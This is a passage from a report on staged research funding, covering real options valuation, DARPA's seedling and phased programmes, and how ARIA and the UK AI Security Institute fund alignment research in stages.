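Next, the expected amount of gas rises from 100 to 145 billion cubic feet. That amount would be worth $326 million at the subjective approach's price per cubic foot, close to the $322 million under the marketed asset disclaimer. Using a tree instead of Black–Scholes makes little difference. With the same $268 million field and 25% volatility, Black–Scholes gives an option value of about $106 million, compared with $113 million from the tree.

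The remaining differences come from the methods. The decision tree uses the same forecasts as the marketed asset disclaimer but discounts them at 3% instead of 13%, which raises the field's value from $322 million to $474 million. Neither rate is right for the whole project. The 13% rate reduces the field's value for the risk that it contains little gas, even though shareholders can spread that risk across many investments and so need no extra return for bearing it. The 3% rate makes no allowance for gas price risk, which does have a market price. The integrated approach adjusts only for gas price risk, which cuts the field's value by more than half.

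The advice is also less stable than the table suggests. In the classic approach, raising the volatility from 25% to 27%, which is within the range implied by Newfield's traded options, lifts the option's value just above its $20 million price. In the subjective approach, the option is worth only $1 million more than immediate purchase. Both calculations assume that the field loses no value during the delay. If it lost as much over two years as it does under the marketed asset disclaimer, the subjective option would be worth about $42 million, and buying the field now would be the better choice.

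A fairer comparison would use the same geology and gas-price forecast for all five approaches. That would probably narrow the range of values, but the dispute over which risks justify a discount would remain.

### When option pricing and decision analysis agree

*Valuing Risky Projects* (Smith and Nau, 1995) showed that option pricing and decision analysis must give consistent results when analysts apply both correctly. Borison's decision tree leaves out the market price of gas-price risk, so it doesn't contradict this finding.

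Their method for projects with both kinds of risk is the integrated approach in Borison's table. Smith and McCardle used it to value an oil property in west Texas. It uses backward induction, with three steps in each period:

1. For each possible market outcome, such as a high or low oil price, the analyst uses the firm's own probabilities to reduce the private risks to a single sum, the certain amount the firm would accept in their place.
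2. The analyst averages these sums across the market outcomes, using risk-neutral probabilities taken from market prices.
3. The analyst discounts the average at the risk-free rate and adds the period's cash flow.

Suppose a company pays for research into a mining process that has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the company can spend $60 million on a plant that will be worth $70 million or $40 million, depending on the same events that move the share price in the earlier example. If the share price is high, the research gives a 20% chance of gaining $10 million, worth $2 million to a company that doesn't mind the risk of failure. If the share price is low, the research is worth nothing. The risk-neutral probability of a high price is one-third, so the research is worth $0.67 million. A manager who thinks a high price has a 60% chance might want to pay $1.2 million for the research,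 but could bet on that belief more cheaply by buying the shares.

The first step also allows for a firm that dislikes risk. Smith and McCardle's formula for the certain amount is −R × ln(E[e^(−v/R)]), where v is the uncertain value and R is the firm's risk tolerance, in dollars. A 10% chance of $30 million has an expected value of $3 million, but the chance is worth $2.6 million to a firm with a risk tolerance of $100 million and only $1 million to one with a risk tolerance of $10 million. The method assumes that trading can hedge the market risks perfectly, and that private information about the project doesn't help predict future security prices.

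When there are no market risks, the second step is unnecessary. Smith's 1999 advice is to discount the project's expected value at the risk-free rate. The seed-grant example also used expected value, but without discounting. A decision tree is therefore not an inferior substitute for option pricing in this case. But the result is the project's value to a particular funder, given its beliefs, and another funder can reach a different figure without making a mistake.

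### Can the project stand in for the missing asset?

The marketed asset disclaimer goes further and is meant to estimate what the market would pay. Copeland and Antikarov (2005), in *Real Options: Meeting the Georgetown Challenge*, defend it by arguing that most corporate projects have no closely matching traded asset, so the project's own NPV is the best candidate for an asset perfectly correlated with it. Borison replies that this makes the option value consistent with the project's estimated value even when both are badly wrong.

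Smith (2005), in *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems*, finds the assumption reasonable for someone who wants to know what a project would sell for in a market. His main complaint is about how volatility is estimated. A published example of an oil project had used Copeland and Antikarov's procedure, which simulates the project's future cash flows and uses the spread in its value after one year as the volatility. But each simulated value depended on the outcomes of all ten years, so the procedure treated ten years of uncertainty as if the owner would resolve it in one. When Smith reduced the volatility from 46.6% to 25.5%, the value of the project's options fell from about $40 million to $19.6 million.

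Brandão, Dyer and Hahn, whose example it was, accepted the point in *Response to Comments on Brandão et al. (2005)*. They revised the procedure and got a volatility of 27.9%. Their simple tree then valued the project at $418 million, compared with $421 million from Smith's simulation of a fuller model. They describe this difference as less than 1%, but it is about 10% of the value of the options. The project is worth $392 million without them, so they add $26 million in the tree and $29 million in the simulation. That may still be close enough for many decisions.

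The original error went unnoticed until an outside specialist found it, although the project was simple and had only two uncertain quantities. A research funder would have more trouble noticing a similar mistake because it has no oil price or production record to check the answer against.

### How far the answer depends on the model

Model risk is the chance that a valuation is wrong because the analyst chose the wrong model or assumptions. In *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation*, Alexander and Chen (2018) study this risk for investments that nobody can hedge. They conclude that such an option has no unique value and that its calculated value is useful only for helping an individual decision-maker rank opportunities.

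In their most striking example, an investor has the option to buy a project at its market price at the time of purchase. The project is worth $1 million today, and the investor expects its price to grow by 20% a year. For a very cautious investor, raising volatility from 20% to 40% reduces the option's value 211-fold, from $241,868 to $1,148. For an investor with four times the risk tolerance, the value falls only from $713,812 to $167,716. If the cautious investor expects growth of 10% instead, the option is worth just $109 at 20% volatility.

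This is an extreme case, because the purchase price rises and falls with the project's value and gives the investor no protection against volatility. The option behaves more normally when the price is fixed. Even then, a very cautious investor values it at $49,385 with one decision a year and $93,115 with one a month, while for an investor indifferent to risk, switching from yearly to monthly decisions raises the value by only about 5%. A funder could therefore make a strong or weak case for frequent gates by changing how cautious it claims to be.

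Lint went back to three option valuations of real research projects to see what had happened. The first was for a new iron-making process at the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens. Analysts took the project's volatility from the price history of coal and oil, which left out the managers' main worry, whether the process would work at full scale. The technology then changed, an American partner joined, and the supposed deadline for using the process disappeared because the old plant kept running.

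The other two projects were at Philips, the Dutch electronics company. One was a system for storing data on optical tape, which Philips dropped after technical problems raised its cost and DVDs made it unnecessary. The other was a plan to develop two new video-tape standards at once, which Philips abandoned partly because the existing VHS standard remained strong. The models omitted the events that decided the outcomes. This is a more serious problem than the failures, which don't by themselves show that the valuations were wrong, since an option can be worth buying and still expire worthless.

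Lint assumed complete markets, in which trading can hedge every risk, partly because of Smith and Nau's result that option pricing and decision analysis give essentially the same answer. But that result holds only if the analyst applies both methods correctly, and using option pricing without a replicating portfolio is not correct. Lint's practical suggestion to combine option models with simple scoring methods is more persuasive.

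*Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis Models* describes a process that combines the two methods. Westinghouse's research centre tested it on 13 very early projects and later used it more widely. The process could lead to radically different funding choices from NPV. The pilot shows that a laboratory can use the process on early research, but its choices are not necessarily better than those based on NPV.

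Most companies don't use real options valuation. In 2002, 1.6% of finance chiefs at Fortune 1000 companies used it, while 85.1% often used NPV, according to Ivey Business Journal's *Making Real Options Valuation a Real Option*. In *Management views on real options in capital budgeting*, Saadi, Baker and Dutta (2011) found that 36 of 214 Canadian firms used real options, fewer than used any of the other eight techniques in the survey. In *The use of real option theory in Scandinavia's largest companies*, Horn, Kjærland and colleagues (2015) found that 6% of the largest companies in Norway, Denmark and Sweden used real options. Use was higher in energy and biotechnology, and among firms that spend heavily on R&D.

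Managers in both the Canadian and Scandinavian surveys gave lack of knowledge as the reason for not using real options. They may be right, but people who have never used a method can't say much about whether it would have helped them. The surveys also miss firms that stage their projects sensibly without calculating an option value.

### What alignment research lacks

Alignment research has almost none of the inputs these methods require. It usually brings in no revenue, so there are no cash flows from which to calculate an NPV. The marketed asset disclaimer therefore fails at its first step, which uses that NPV in place of a market price.

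There is also no agreed unit of value. An oil company's shareholders can agree that they want money, but research funders may have different goals. One may want to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, another to make current models more reliable, and a third to train researchers. They could agree on everything a project will achieve and still value it very differently.

Without a price history, a funder might follow Merck and estimate volatility from the share prices of AI companies, but those prices mainly reflect what investors expect the companies to earn. Rapid progress in AI could raise share prices and make an alignment method more valuable, because people would need it sooner, but it could also make the method worthless by leaving no time to finish it. Share prices don't show which effect is larger.

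Unlike a drug developer, the funder also has few comparable past projects, and alignment researchers still disagree about which of their earlier directions succeeded.

Some costs, such as computing time, do have a market price, which a funder could use the way the integrated approach uses the gas price. But whether the idea works is still a private risk, and that risk usually matters far more to the decision.

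### What a funder can still calculate

A decision tree with stated probabilities needs no market. The hardest input is V, the worth of a success, but a funder can leave it blank and calculate how large it would have to be. As before, K is the cost of the follow-on programme and p the chance that the direction is promising. Let c be the cost of the seed grant, a the chance of a good signal if the direction is promising, and b the chance if it isn't. If the funder continues only after a good signal, and discounting is ignored, the seed grant pays for itself when

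V > K + [(1 − p)bK + c] ÷ (pa).

The next table uses invented figures: a $100,000 seed grant, a $2 million follow-on programme, and a good signal from 70% of promising directions and 20% of the others.

| Chance that the direction is promising | Worth of a success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | $8.6m |
| 5% | $15.7m |
| 2% | $37.1m |
| 1% | $72.9m |

A funder without a dollar value for its results can compare them with its ordinary grants. At a 2% chance of success, a success would have to do as much good as $37.1 million spent on those grants. People may find even that comparison hard, but they can often say whether the true figure is far above or below the threshold. If every adviser thinks a success would be worth more than $100 million of ordinary grants, the decision is the same whether the chance is 2% or 10%. If they think it would be worth about $20 million, the decision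 depends on which chance is right, and the funder knows to investigate that.

Ranges are safer than single figures for the same reason, and they also show which estimates deserve attention. Doubling the false-alarm rate to 40% raises the 2% threshold from $37.1 million to $65.1 million, so the funder should ask how often a bad idea would produce an encouraging first year.

Sometimes a funder can rank proposals without knowing V. Suppose two teams are pursuing the same result. The first has a 3% chance of reaching it through a funded programme, at an expected cost of $0.4 million, and the second has a 2% chance at $0.6 million. The first is better whatever the result is worth. If the expected costs are instead $0.8 million for the first and $0.5 million for the second, the first is better only if a success is worth more than $30 million. Ranking is much harder when the proposals aim at different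 results, because the funder must judge how much more one result is worth than the other.

### Do rough numbers discipline judgement?

Defenders of rough numbers say that funders make these judgements anyway, and that writing them down exposes the assumptions. For example, two reviewers who disagree about a grant may find that they agree on its chance of success but not on how much a success would be worth. Luehrman, as quoted by Borison, makes a more modest claim for option pricing. He says that it still gives qualitative insight when its assumptions fail, but that the numbers become less reliable.

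The objection is that numbers this loose can justify any grant. In the example above, a direction with a 2% chance of success fails the test if success is worth $30 million and passes if it is worth $40 million. A reviewer who likes the proposal can write down the higher figure, and nobody can prove it wrong. If success is worth $1 billion, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. Alignment research is especially open to this objection because its supporters can describe success as helping to prevent a global catastrophe.

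A funder can make it harder to choose values that favor a particular proposal by setting a value for each kind of success before reading any proposals and using the same values for all of them. It can also check how many proposals the calculation rejects, because a calculation that approves everything has no effect on the decisions.

Counting how many research directions succeed is a weak test of a funder's estimated chance of success. If the true chance is 2%, a funder that backs 50 directions has a 36% chance of finding no promising one, so a complete failure would be very weak evidence against a 2% estimate. The signals from seed grants are easier to check. With the figures above, about 21% of seed grants should produce a good signal. If 12 of the first 20 do, the funder has probably underestimated how easily a seed grant can look successful, and should recalculate before paying for 12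 follow-on programmes.

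## How does DARPA use seedling grants and phased programmes?

A funder can stage its research without calculating an option value. The best-known example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research that the US military might use. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. About 100 programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years, choose the universities and companies that do the work. The agency calls its seed grants "seedlings" and its follow-on programmes "programs".

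DARPA's early support for the internet and stealth aircraft made it famous, and other agencies have copied it. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) warn that there is still no good evidence on how well DARPA's approach works. They know of only two academic researchers who ever had access to the agency's internal archives. Outsiders rely mostly on interviews and DARPA's own documents, which provide more information about how the agency operates than about how effective it is.

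### From an idea to a programme

In a guide for small businesses, DARPA describes a seedling as a six-to-nine-month project that moves a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". A programme often lasts several years and should take a technology from "possibility" to "capability". A seedling can therefore succeed even if the idea will still probably fail. In the earlier example, a good signal from the seed grant raised the chance of success from 10% to only 31%.

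Outside researchers can propose seedlings through open calls. Under DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office-wide Innovation Solutions Opening Announcement* (2025), which runs until October 2027, a researcher first sends an abstract of up to three pages and may submit a full proposal only if invited. The office gives priority to short studies and experiments that could inform a new programme. It also wants ideas that match its managers' expertise and interests. Selecting for that match could exclude good ideas, but a seedling that interests no manager has little option value, because someone inside DARPA has to argue for the programme.

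The manager argues for a full programme by answering the Heilmeier questions, a former director's list covering a programme's aim, novelty, risks and cost. A good seedling supplies some of the answers. The office director and then DARPA's director decide whether to approve the programme. If they do, the manager publishes a new call for proposals, so the team that did the seedling is not guaranteed a place in the programme. Joshua Elliott, a manager from 2017 to 2023, told Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that he ran a couple of small pilots before a large programme on automating scientific modelling. Once his superiors had approved a programme, he had a budget and broad control over it.

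In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta describe how one seedling led to a larger programme. Gunnar Carlsson, a Stanford mathematician, wanted to use topology, the study of shape, to find patterns in large data sets. Benjamin Mann, a National Science Foundation official who had known him since graduate school, arranged for Carlsson to give a lecture and for Douglas Cochran, a DARPA manager, to attend. Cochran found money for a seedling, which revealed patterns that existing methods had missed. He also used the prospect of a larger programme to recruit Mann to DARPA. Mann arrived in June 2004, used the seedling's results to win the director's approval, and ran the programme, which lasted until about 2008.

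The seedling seems to have given a strong signal, but the people who interpreted it were not neutral. Mann was an old acquaintance of Carlsson's, came to DARPA to run the programme, and later became a vice president of the company Carlsson founded to sell the method. A disappointing result might not have stopped the project. The main safeguard was that Mann still had to persuade the director.

The stealth aircraft programme began with several competing studies. In 1974 DARPA asked aircraft companies how they would make a plane much harder to detect by radar, and paid for small preliminary studies at three of them. Three formal study contracts followed, and Lockheed, which DARPA had not invited, asked to take part without payment. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. DARPA could not yet act on this result, because its director refused to build a prototype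 without the support of the Air Force, which was sceptical and wanted to protect its own fighter programme. After defense officials negotiated that support, Lockheed won the only contract for the next phase in 1976, and its prototype flew in 1977.

Cheney and Van Atta found that DARPA programmes often start with seedlings or other small studies, but not always. DARPA's director personally pushed for the artificial intelligence programme that led to Apple's Siri. Seedlings vary in size, and one manager began his work on magnetic computer memory with a $5 million "super-seedling". Cheney and Van Atta caution that the nine cases they chose, mostly well-known ones, don't represent DARPA as a whole.

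### How many seedlings become programmes?

DARPA does not appear to publish a figure for how often seedlings lead to new programmes. In the presentation *DARPA Contracting*, Nuckols (2025), a member of the agency's contracts office, says only that seedlings "often inform" new programmes.

The share of seedlings that lead to programmes would help show how much option value the seedlings have. If 95% did, a seedling would be closer to a first instalment than a test. If 1% did, and each seedling cost $1 million, DARPA would spend $100 million on seedlings for every programme it started. That could still be worthwhile if the programmes were valuable enough.

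Even an accurate figure would need careful interpretation, because a seedling can be useful by showing DARPA that an idea should be dropped, and one that changes the design of a programme may not be counted. A better test would compare programmes that began with a seedling to similar programmes that did not, but DARPA has not published the data for that either.

### How quickly can a seedling start?

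Contract negotiations can take up much of the time a short project is meant to save. Nuckols describes an accelerated award in which DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office promised to complete the contract within 30 days of the researcher receiving a selection letter. The 30 days excluded the time spent judging the proposal. In return, the researcher had to accept preset conditions. According to Sweetspot, a contracting database, the main ones were that the project had to be unclassified, cost no more than $2 million, and use a contract that reimburses costs.

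The call that offered this award closed on 2 March 2026, according to SamSearch's *Microsystems Technology Office (MTO) Office-wide* (2025). The office became the Multi X Office that May, as DARPA's *MXO Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening* explains.

During its "Seedling Week" in March 2024, DARPA planned to make up to six awards on the same day researchers presented their proposals. A foundation could easily copy the standard terms, since it usually has fewer procurement rules to satisfy.

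### Options written into the contract

In US government contracting, "option" is also a legal term. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases, defines it as a "unilateral right" to buy more goods or services, or to extend the contract, within a specified time (quoted in Ford, 2019, *Common Contracting Options and Considerations*).

Such a contract has a base period, which the government commits to, and one or more option periods, which it may add later. Suppose the base period is one year at $800,000 and the option period is a second year at $1.5 million (invented figures). If the government gives written notice by the agreed date, the contractor must do the second year's work on those terms. If it gives no notice, the contract ends after the first year.

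This is closer to a share option than most research grants are, because the contract fixes the expiry date and the exercise price, or at least a formula for the price.

An option period also means that a project stops unless an official decides to continue it. A funder that has promised five years of money must instead act to stop a failing project, and probably have an unpleasant conversation. Under FAR's *Subpart 17.2* (2026), the official who continues a project must record in writing that the option meets an existing need and is the most advantageous way to do so, that funds are available, and that the contractor's work has been acceptable.

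These rules do not automatically cover research and development services, although agencies may still put options in research contracts. FAR does not apply to "other transactions", the flexible agreements that DARPA often uses for prototypes, so DARPA's rights under them depend on the individual agreement. Nuckols says that DARPA can "usually" exercise options unilaterally, but that adding a task or extending a project at no extra cost always requires both sides to agree.

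An option period works best when the parties can describe the later work in advance, but research often changes unexpectedly. Elliott spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that extracted causal relationships from text. When large language models appeared, he replaced most of it with a fine-tuned model that worked at least as well. He was exercising an option to switch, which required a manager who noticed the change and was willing to discard his own earlier work.

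### AI Exploration

DARPA set up AI Exploration in 2018 to test new AI concepts quickly. In *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), the agency promised that projects would start within three months of each call. Researchers would receive up to $1 million and have 18 months to find out whether their concept was feasible. Successful projects could lead to larger programmes.

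ExecutiveGov describes a DARPA call from the same line of AI research, on modelling teams of people and machines. It had two phases, a feasibility study followed by a proof of concept. DARPA can stop after the first phase, but that saves at most the rest of the $1 million. As with a seedling, the more valuable option is the programme that might follow, which the researcher's contract does not include.

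The scheme may have ended, at least in this form. Its latest announcement closed on 4 December 2025, according to SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), and DARPA does not appear to have issued another.

DARPA still funds AI research in stages. Its 2026 CLARA programme has a first phase for theory and early experiments and a second to extend the results to more AI methods, and it ties payments to milestones, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

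A newer scheme, AI Forge, is closer to alignment research. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announces university projects on making AI systems understandable to people, keeping them under human control and protecting them from attack. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) gives their expected size as $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year. DARPA intends to revisit the list of research problems every six months because the field changes quickly, which would mean three reviews over the length of an 18-month feasibility study.

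### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative has much larger steps. It aims to find out whether anyone can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than the cost of building and running it. A company passes through up to three stages. DARPA gives the following limits and participants as of 8 October 2026.

| Stage | What the company does | Maximum award | Active companies |
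|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a machine it could plausibly build | $1m | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | Plans the research, its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | $15m | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Works with government testers to check that the machine can be built and will work | $300m | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

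The early stages cost little compared with the wasted Stage C awards they might prevent. If every company received the maximum, Stage A would pay for itself by preventing one such award for every 300 companies examined. Stages A and B would together cost $16 million per company, so they would need to prevent one for about every 19 companies. This calculation omits the cost of rejecting a company that would have succeeded, which could be far larger.

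DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2025) states that the agency judges proposals against its criteria and not against each other, so every company could succeed, or none could. But DARPA says that it can evaluate only as many approaches as it has money for, and six full Stage C awards would come to $1.8 billion.

DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, partly because different technologies face different obstacles. Each company could still have a low chance of success. If the 15 companies in the table had equal and independent chances, each would need only about a 4.5% chance for at least one success to be more likely than not. Their chances are surely neither equal nor fully independent, but the calculation shows why a funder might support many approaches that will each probably fail.

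It is too early to say how strict the gates are. Nearly 20 companies entered Stage A in April 2025 (DARPA, 2025). DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) lists 11 that had reached the yearlong Stage B by November. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four of those moved to Stage C in October 2026. The other seven were still in Stage B. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had reached the final stage through an earlier pilot scheme.

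DARPA removes companies from its list when they finish one stage and restores them once they sign a contract for the next, so a missing company has not necessarily failed. New companies can also still join. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) invited Stage A applications from companies with approaches DARPA had not yet examined. A funder that closed entry after the first round would lose the chance to support an idea that became plausible later.

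### What would a small foundation lack?

DARPA's managers follow projects closely and can act on what they learn. They can also choose projects without outside peer review. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the freedom to design programmes, choose projects and then change them works best as a package, though they say nobody has yet tested this for research funding. ARPA-E, the energy agency modelled on DARPA, has used the same freedom to cancel some projects that missed their milestones.

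A small foundation may have even more freedom, since two or three people can often make its decisions, but expertise and time are harder to find. Elliott describes working-group calls five times a week, site visits, and meetings of up to 200 people every six months. He also says he took on too many programmes and began to miss things. A foundation officer with 40 grants cannot manage any of them this closely, and may notice signs that a project is going well or badly only when the final report arrives.

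The most serious gap is probably follow-on money. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that more than half of the finished projects at a US Army innovation laboratory stalled as prototypes because they had no long-term funding. One was a robotic arm for lifting artillery shells, which passed its test and cut loading time by more than half, but the Army spent the money on something else.

DARPA can pay for both a seedling and the programme that follows. The military is a possible customer for the results, but adoption isn't guaranteed. GAO, the US government's spending watchdog, found that DARPA treats getting its technology into use as a secondary priority and that its programme reviews don't regularly cover plans for getting it adopted.

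A foundation can deal with part of this problem by holding money back. In the earlier invented example, a seed grant costs $100,000, a follow-on programme costs $2 million, and about 21% of seed grants produce a good signal. With $3 million, a foundation could make five seed grants, expect about one good signal, and have enough left to pay for the programme. If it spent everything on 30 seed grants, it would expect about six good signals but have no money left to follow up on any of them.

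DARPA can also buy outside verification more easily. For the quantum initiative it recruits separate testing teams, and it may refuse to fund an organisation as both tester and competitor. IBM (2026) says that independent experts will test its hardware, engineering and designs in Stage C. In Data Center Dynamics' *DARPA announces 15 companies selected for first phase*, the initiative's manager said that a full-size team would examine each company's components and algorithms as the company develops them. That effort makes sense before a $300 million commitment, but for a $100,000 grant it would cost more than the research. A foundation making a grant of that size could instead pay one independent researcher to repeat the main experiment.

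The testers also need something definite to test. The quantum initiative generally measures a machine's value in dollars, but alignment funders have no agreed unit. Azoulay and colleagues think that DARPA's approach suits problems with measurable goals and progress, and that it would exclude many open-ended attempts to understand something.

Verification can partly make up for a lack of follow-on money if it persuades someone else to pay. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* describes how, before 2001, DARPA's support helped validate new research directions for other funders and for industry. A small foundation's approval is less persuasive, so before making the seed grant, the foundation could ask a larger funder what result would persuade that funder to pay for the next stage and whose judgement of the result it would trust.

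## How is alignment research funded in stages today?

Some funders of alignment research split their money into stages, while others make a single grant and promise nothing more. The clearest example of staging comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency similar to DARPA. In 2025 ARIA paid several teams to prepare for one £18 million award, then cancelled the award before choosing a winner. It cancelled the award because AI developed elsewhere was improving faster than it had expected, not because of anything the teams discovered.

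### ARIA's plan for Technical Area 2

The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and ends in 2027. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let powerful AI help run something like a power grid only if a mathematical proof showed that the AI's actions were safe enough. Technical Area 1 would build tools for writing mathematical models of the world and precise safety requirements. Technical Area 2 would train AI systems to help write those models, propose solutions and prove them safe. Technical Area 3 would apply the results to industries such as energy and transport.

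ARIA wanted a single non-profit organisation to carry out all of Technical Area 2. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for Phase 1 published in April, offered £1 million in total to up to five teams. Each team would have one or two full-time people and spend three and a half months writing a full proposal for Phase 2. The proposal had to cover the research and the new organisation's legal form, board and security, because criminals or hostile states could misuse the technology. ARIA hoped that Phase 1 would produce more good proposals and "help derisk the large Phase 2 award".

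This seed grant was unusual because it paid for planning instead of experiments. ARIA could learn from it which team had the best plan, but little about whether the research would work.

Phase 1 teams also had no guarantee of follow-on money. The Phase 2 call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), let anyone compete for the £18 million, including teams without Phase 1 funding. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. ARIA had warned from the start that it might fund nobody.

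The £1 million budget is the best available figure for what Phase 1 cost. ARIA says it funded "a handful of teams", but it does not appear to have published how much it spent or what the teams proposed. The full budget would be under 6% of the planned award. The £1 million excludes ARIA's staff time and the work of applicants who prepared Phase 2 proposals without a grant.

### Why ARIA stopped

David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He thought many of the abilities Technical Area 2 was meant to develop would arrive soon without ARIA's help. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought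 it more likely than not that ARIA would select no one.

Even so, Dalrymple planned to finish the selection until ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. "Once I realised that was a real option, I quickly agreed," he said. He meant "real option" in the everyday sense, but the technical sense also fits, because ARIA had reserved the right to make no award in April. Dalrymple had not thought of using that right early. Once he did, the decision took one call with the chief executive. ARIA published the interview on 28 November 2025, but Dalrymple places the decision close to the 1 October application deadline.

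In the seed-grant calculation, the news changed V, the value of a success, but not p, the chance of success. A funder should count only the difference its grant makes. If AI companies would produce the same ability a year later anyway, the grant only brings it forward by a year, however good the team is. A gate that tested only the quality of the proposals would have missed the change in V.

ARIA had required applicants to measure what existing tools could already do and to predict how much of the next two years' progress would come from their own work and how much from general advances in AI. Their answers may have influenced the decision, but Dalrymple attributes it to the trend across "the last four or five frontier models".

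### What Phase 1 bought

The cancellation is a good argument for not committing £18 million too early, but a much weaker one for seed grants, because ARIA would have seen the new models by the autumn even without funding Phase 1.

Suppose, using invented figures, that in April ARIA thought the award would turn out to be worth either £30 million or £5 million, with equal probability, depending on progress elsewhere. Committing £18 million immediately would lose £0.5 million on average. Waiting until the autumn, and making the award only if it was still worth £30 million, would gain £6 million on average. Phase 1 contributes nothing to that gain. To recover its £1 million cost, it would have to raise the value of the award by at least £2 million in the half of cases where ARIA went ahead. Phase 1 could plausibly add that much when the winner must set up a new organisation, but the cancellation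 doesn't show that it did.

Cancelling did not save the full £18 million either, because ARIA might have chosen nobody anyway, and it might have been able to stop funding a winning team that missed its milestones. The more certain benefits were that reviewers and applicants didn't have to spend time on the rest of the selection, and that ARIA could use the money elsewhere sooner.

Later evidence partly supports Dalrymple's forecast. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, cites a test by Bursuc and colleagues of whether language models could write programs and prove that the programs met a specification. Without special training, the models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a programming language designed for such proofs), 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean. The test did not cover physical systems such as power grids, which were also part of Technical Area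 2.

Better AI models would not create the organisation ARIA had wanted either. Its board, security and legal commitment to the public interest were a large part of the plan, and no company was likely to supply them by default. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

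Stopping one part of a programme can also cause problems for the others. The Technical Area 2 organisation was supposed to approve requirements for some Technical Area 1 tools in 2026 and take over maintaining their code in 2027. Ammann now lists the long-term care of those tools among the programme's open questions.

### Where the money went next

ARIA exercised an option to switch when it moved the £18 million to Technical Area 1. The tools will now cover software and computer hardware as well as physical systems. ARIA then reviewed the rest of the programme and dropped the planned second phase of Technical Area 3, according to updates on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It let the existing Technical Area 3 projects finish and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

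The £20 million cybersecurity call has much shorter stages. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build critical software and prove it is secure. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a system, a separate team spends one week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. ARIA must approve every new target. A project running from September 2026 to November 2027 would have about eight cycles.

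This gives ARIA frequent chances to respond when AI models improve. It has an option to switch every eight weeks, and it may add money for teams whose software is ready for wide use, which is an option to expand. The funding terms determine whether it can also abandon a team after a bad cycle. But testing and review take up a quarter of the schedule. That may be reasonable for software, where attackers can produce a clear result in a week, but it would work poorly for mathematical theory.

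In December 2026 ARIA was still accepting applications and reviewing them every quarter, according to the scheme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA again reserves the right to make no awards.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs a broader scheme called the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and announced the first 60 grants in February 2026 (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). By then the fund had grown to £27 million.

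AISI's website for the scheme, *The Alignment Project*, now lists over 60 projects and over £27 million in awards. Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

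In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI recommends that most projects last 6 to 24 months and that those it funds directly last 4 to 6 months. The funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after the researchers submit a milestone report, and researchers typically have a monthly call with an AISI expert. If a project cannot be completed, the funders review it and may end the grant or ask for some of the money back.

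These controls are useful, but they are not gates in the sense used here, because AISI describes no scheduled decision about whether the research direction still deserves money. Researchers must report on milestones, and the review deals with projects that cannot finish. ARIA instead faced a project that somebody could have finished but that no longer seemed worth the cost.

Researchers apply to the scheme in two stages. They first submit a short expression of interest, and those who are shortlisted spend about four weeks improving the full proposal with an AISI expert, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, also takes expressions of interest in its request for technical AI safety proposals. Such a process can improve a plan, but it ends before the research begins, so it can't show whether the idea works.

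Follow-on money is not guaranteed either. Researchers who need more can request it with a new budget and a reason, but AISI warns that it may refuse. The British government also promised a second round of grants when it announced the first in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, AISI still expected to reopen applications that summer, according to *Our priority research areas*, but by August it thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026. A team with a six-month grant could therefore have finished by the autumn with no new round to apply for.

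In October the government pledged another £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI also expects to run other academic grant schemes, so alignment research may receive more money, but neither plan entitles the first-round projects to any of it.

### Annual renewals and planned second phases

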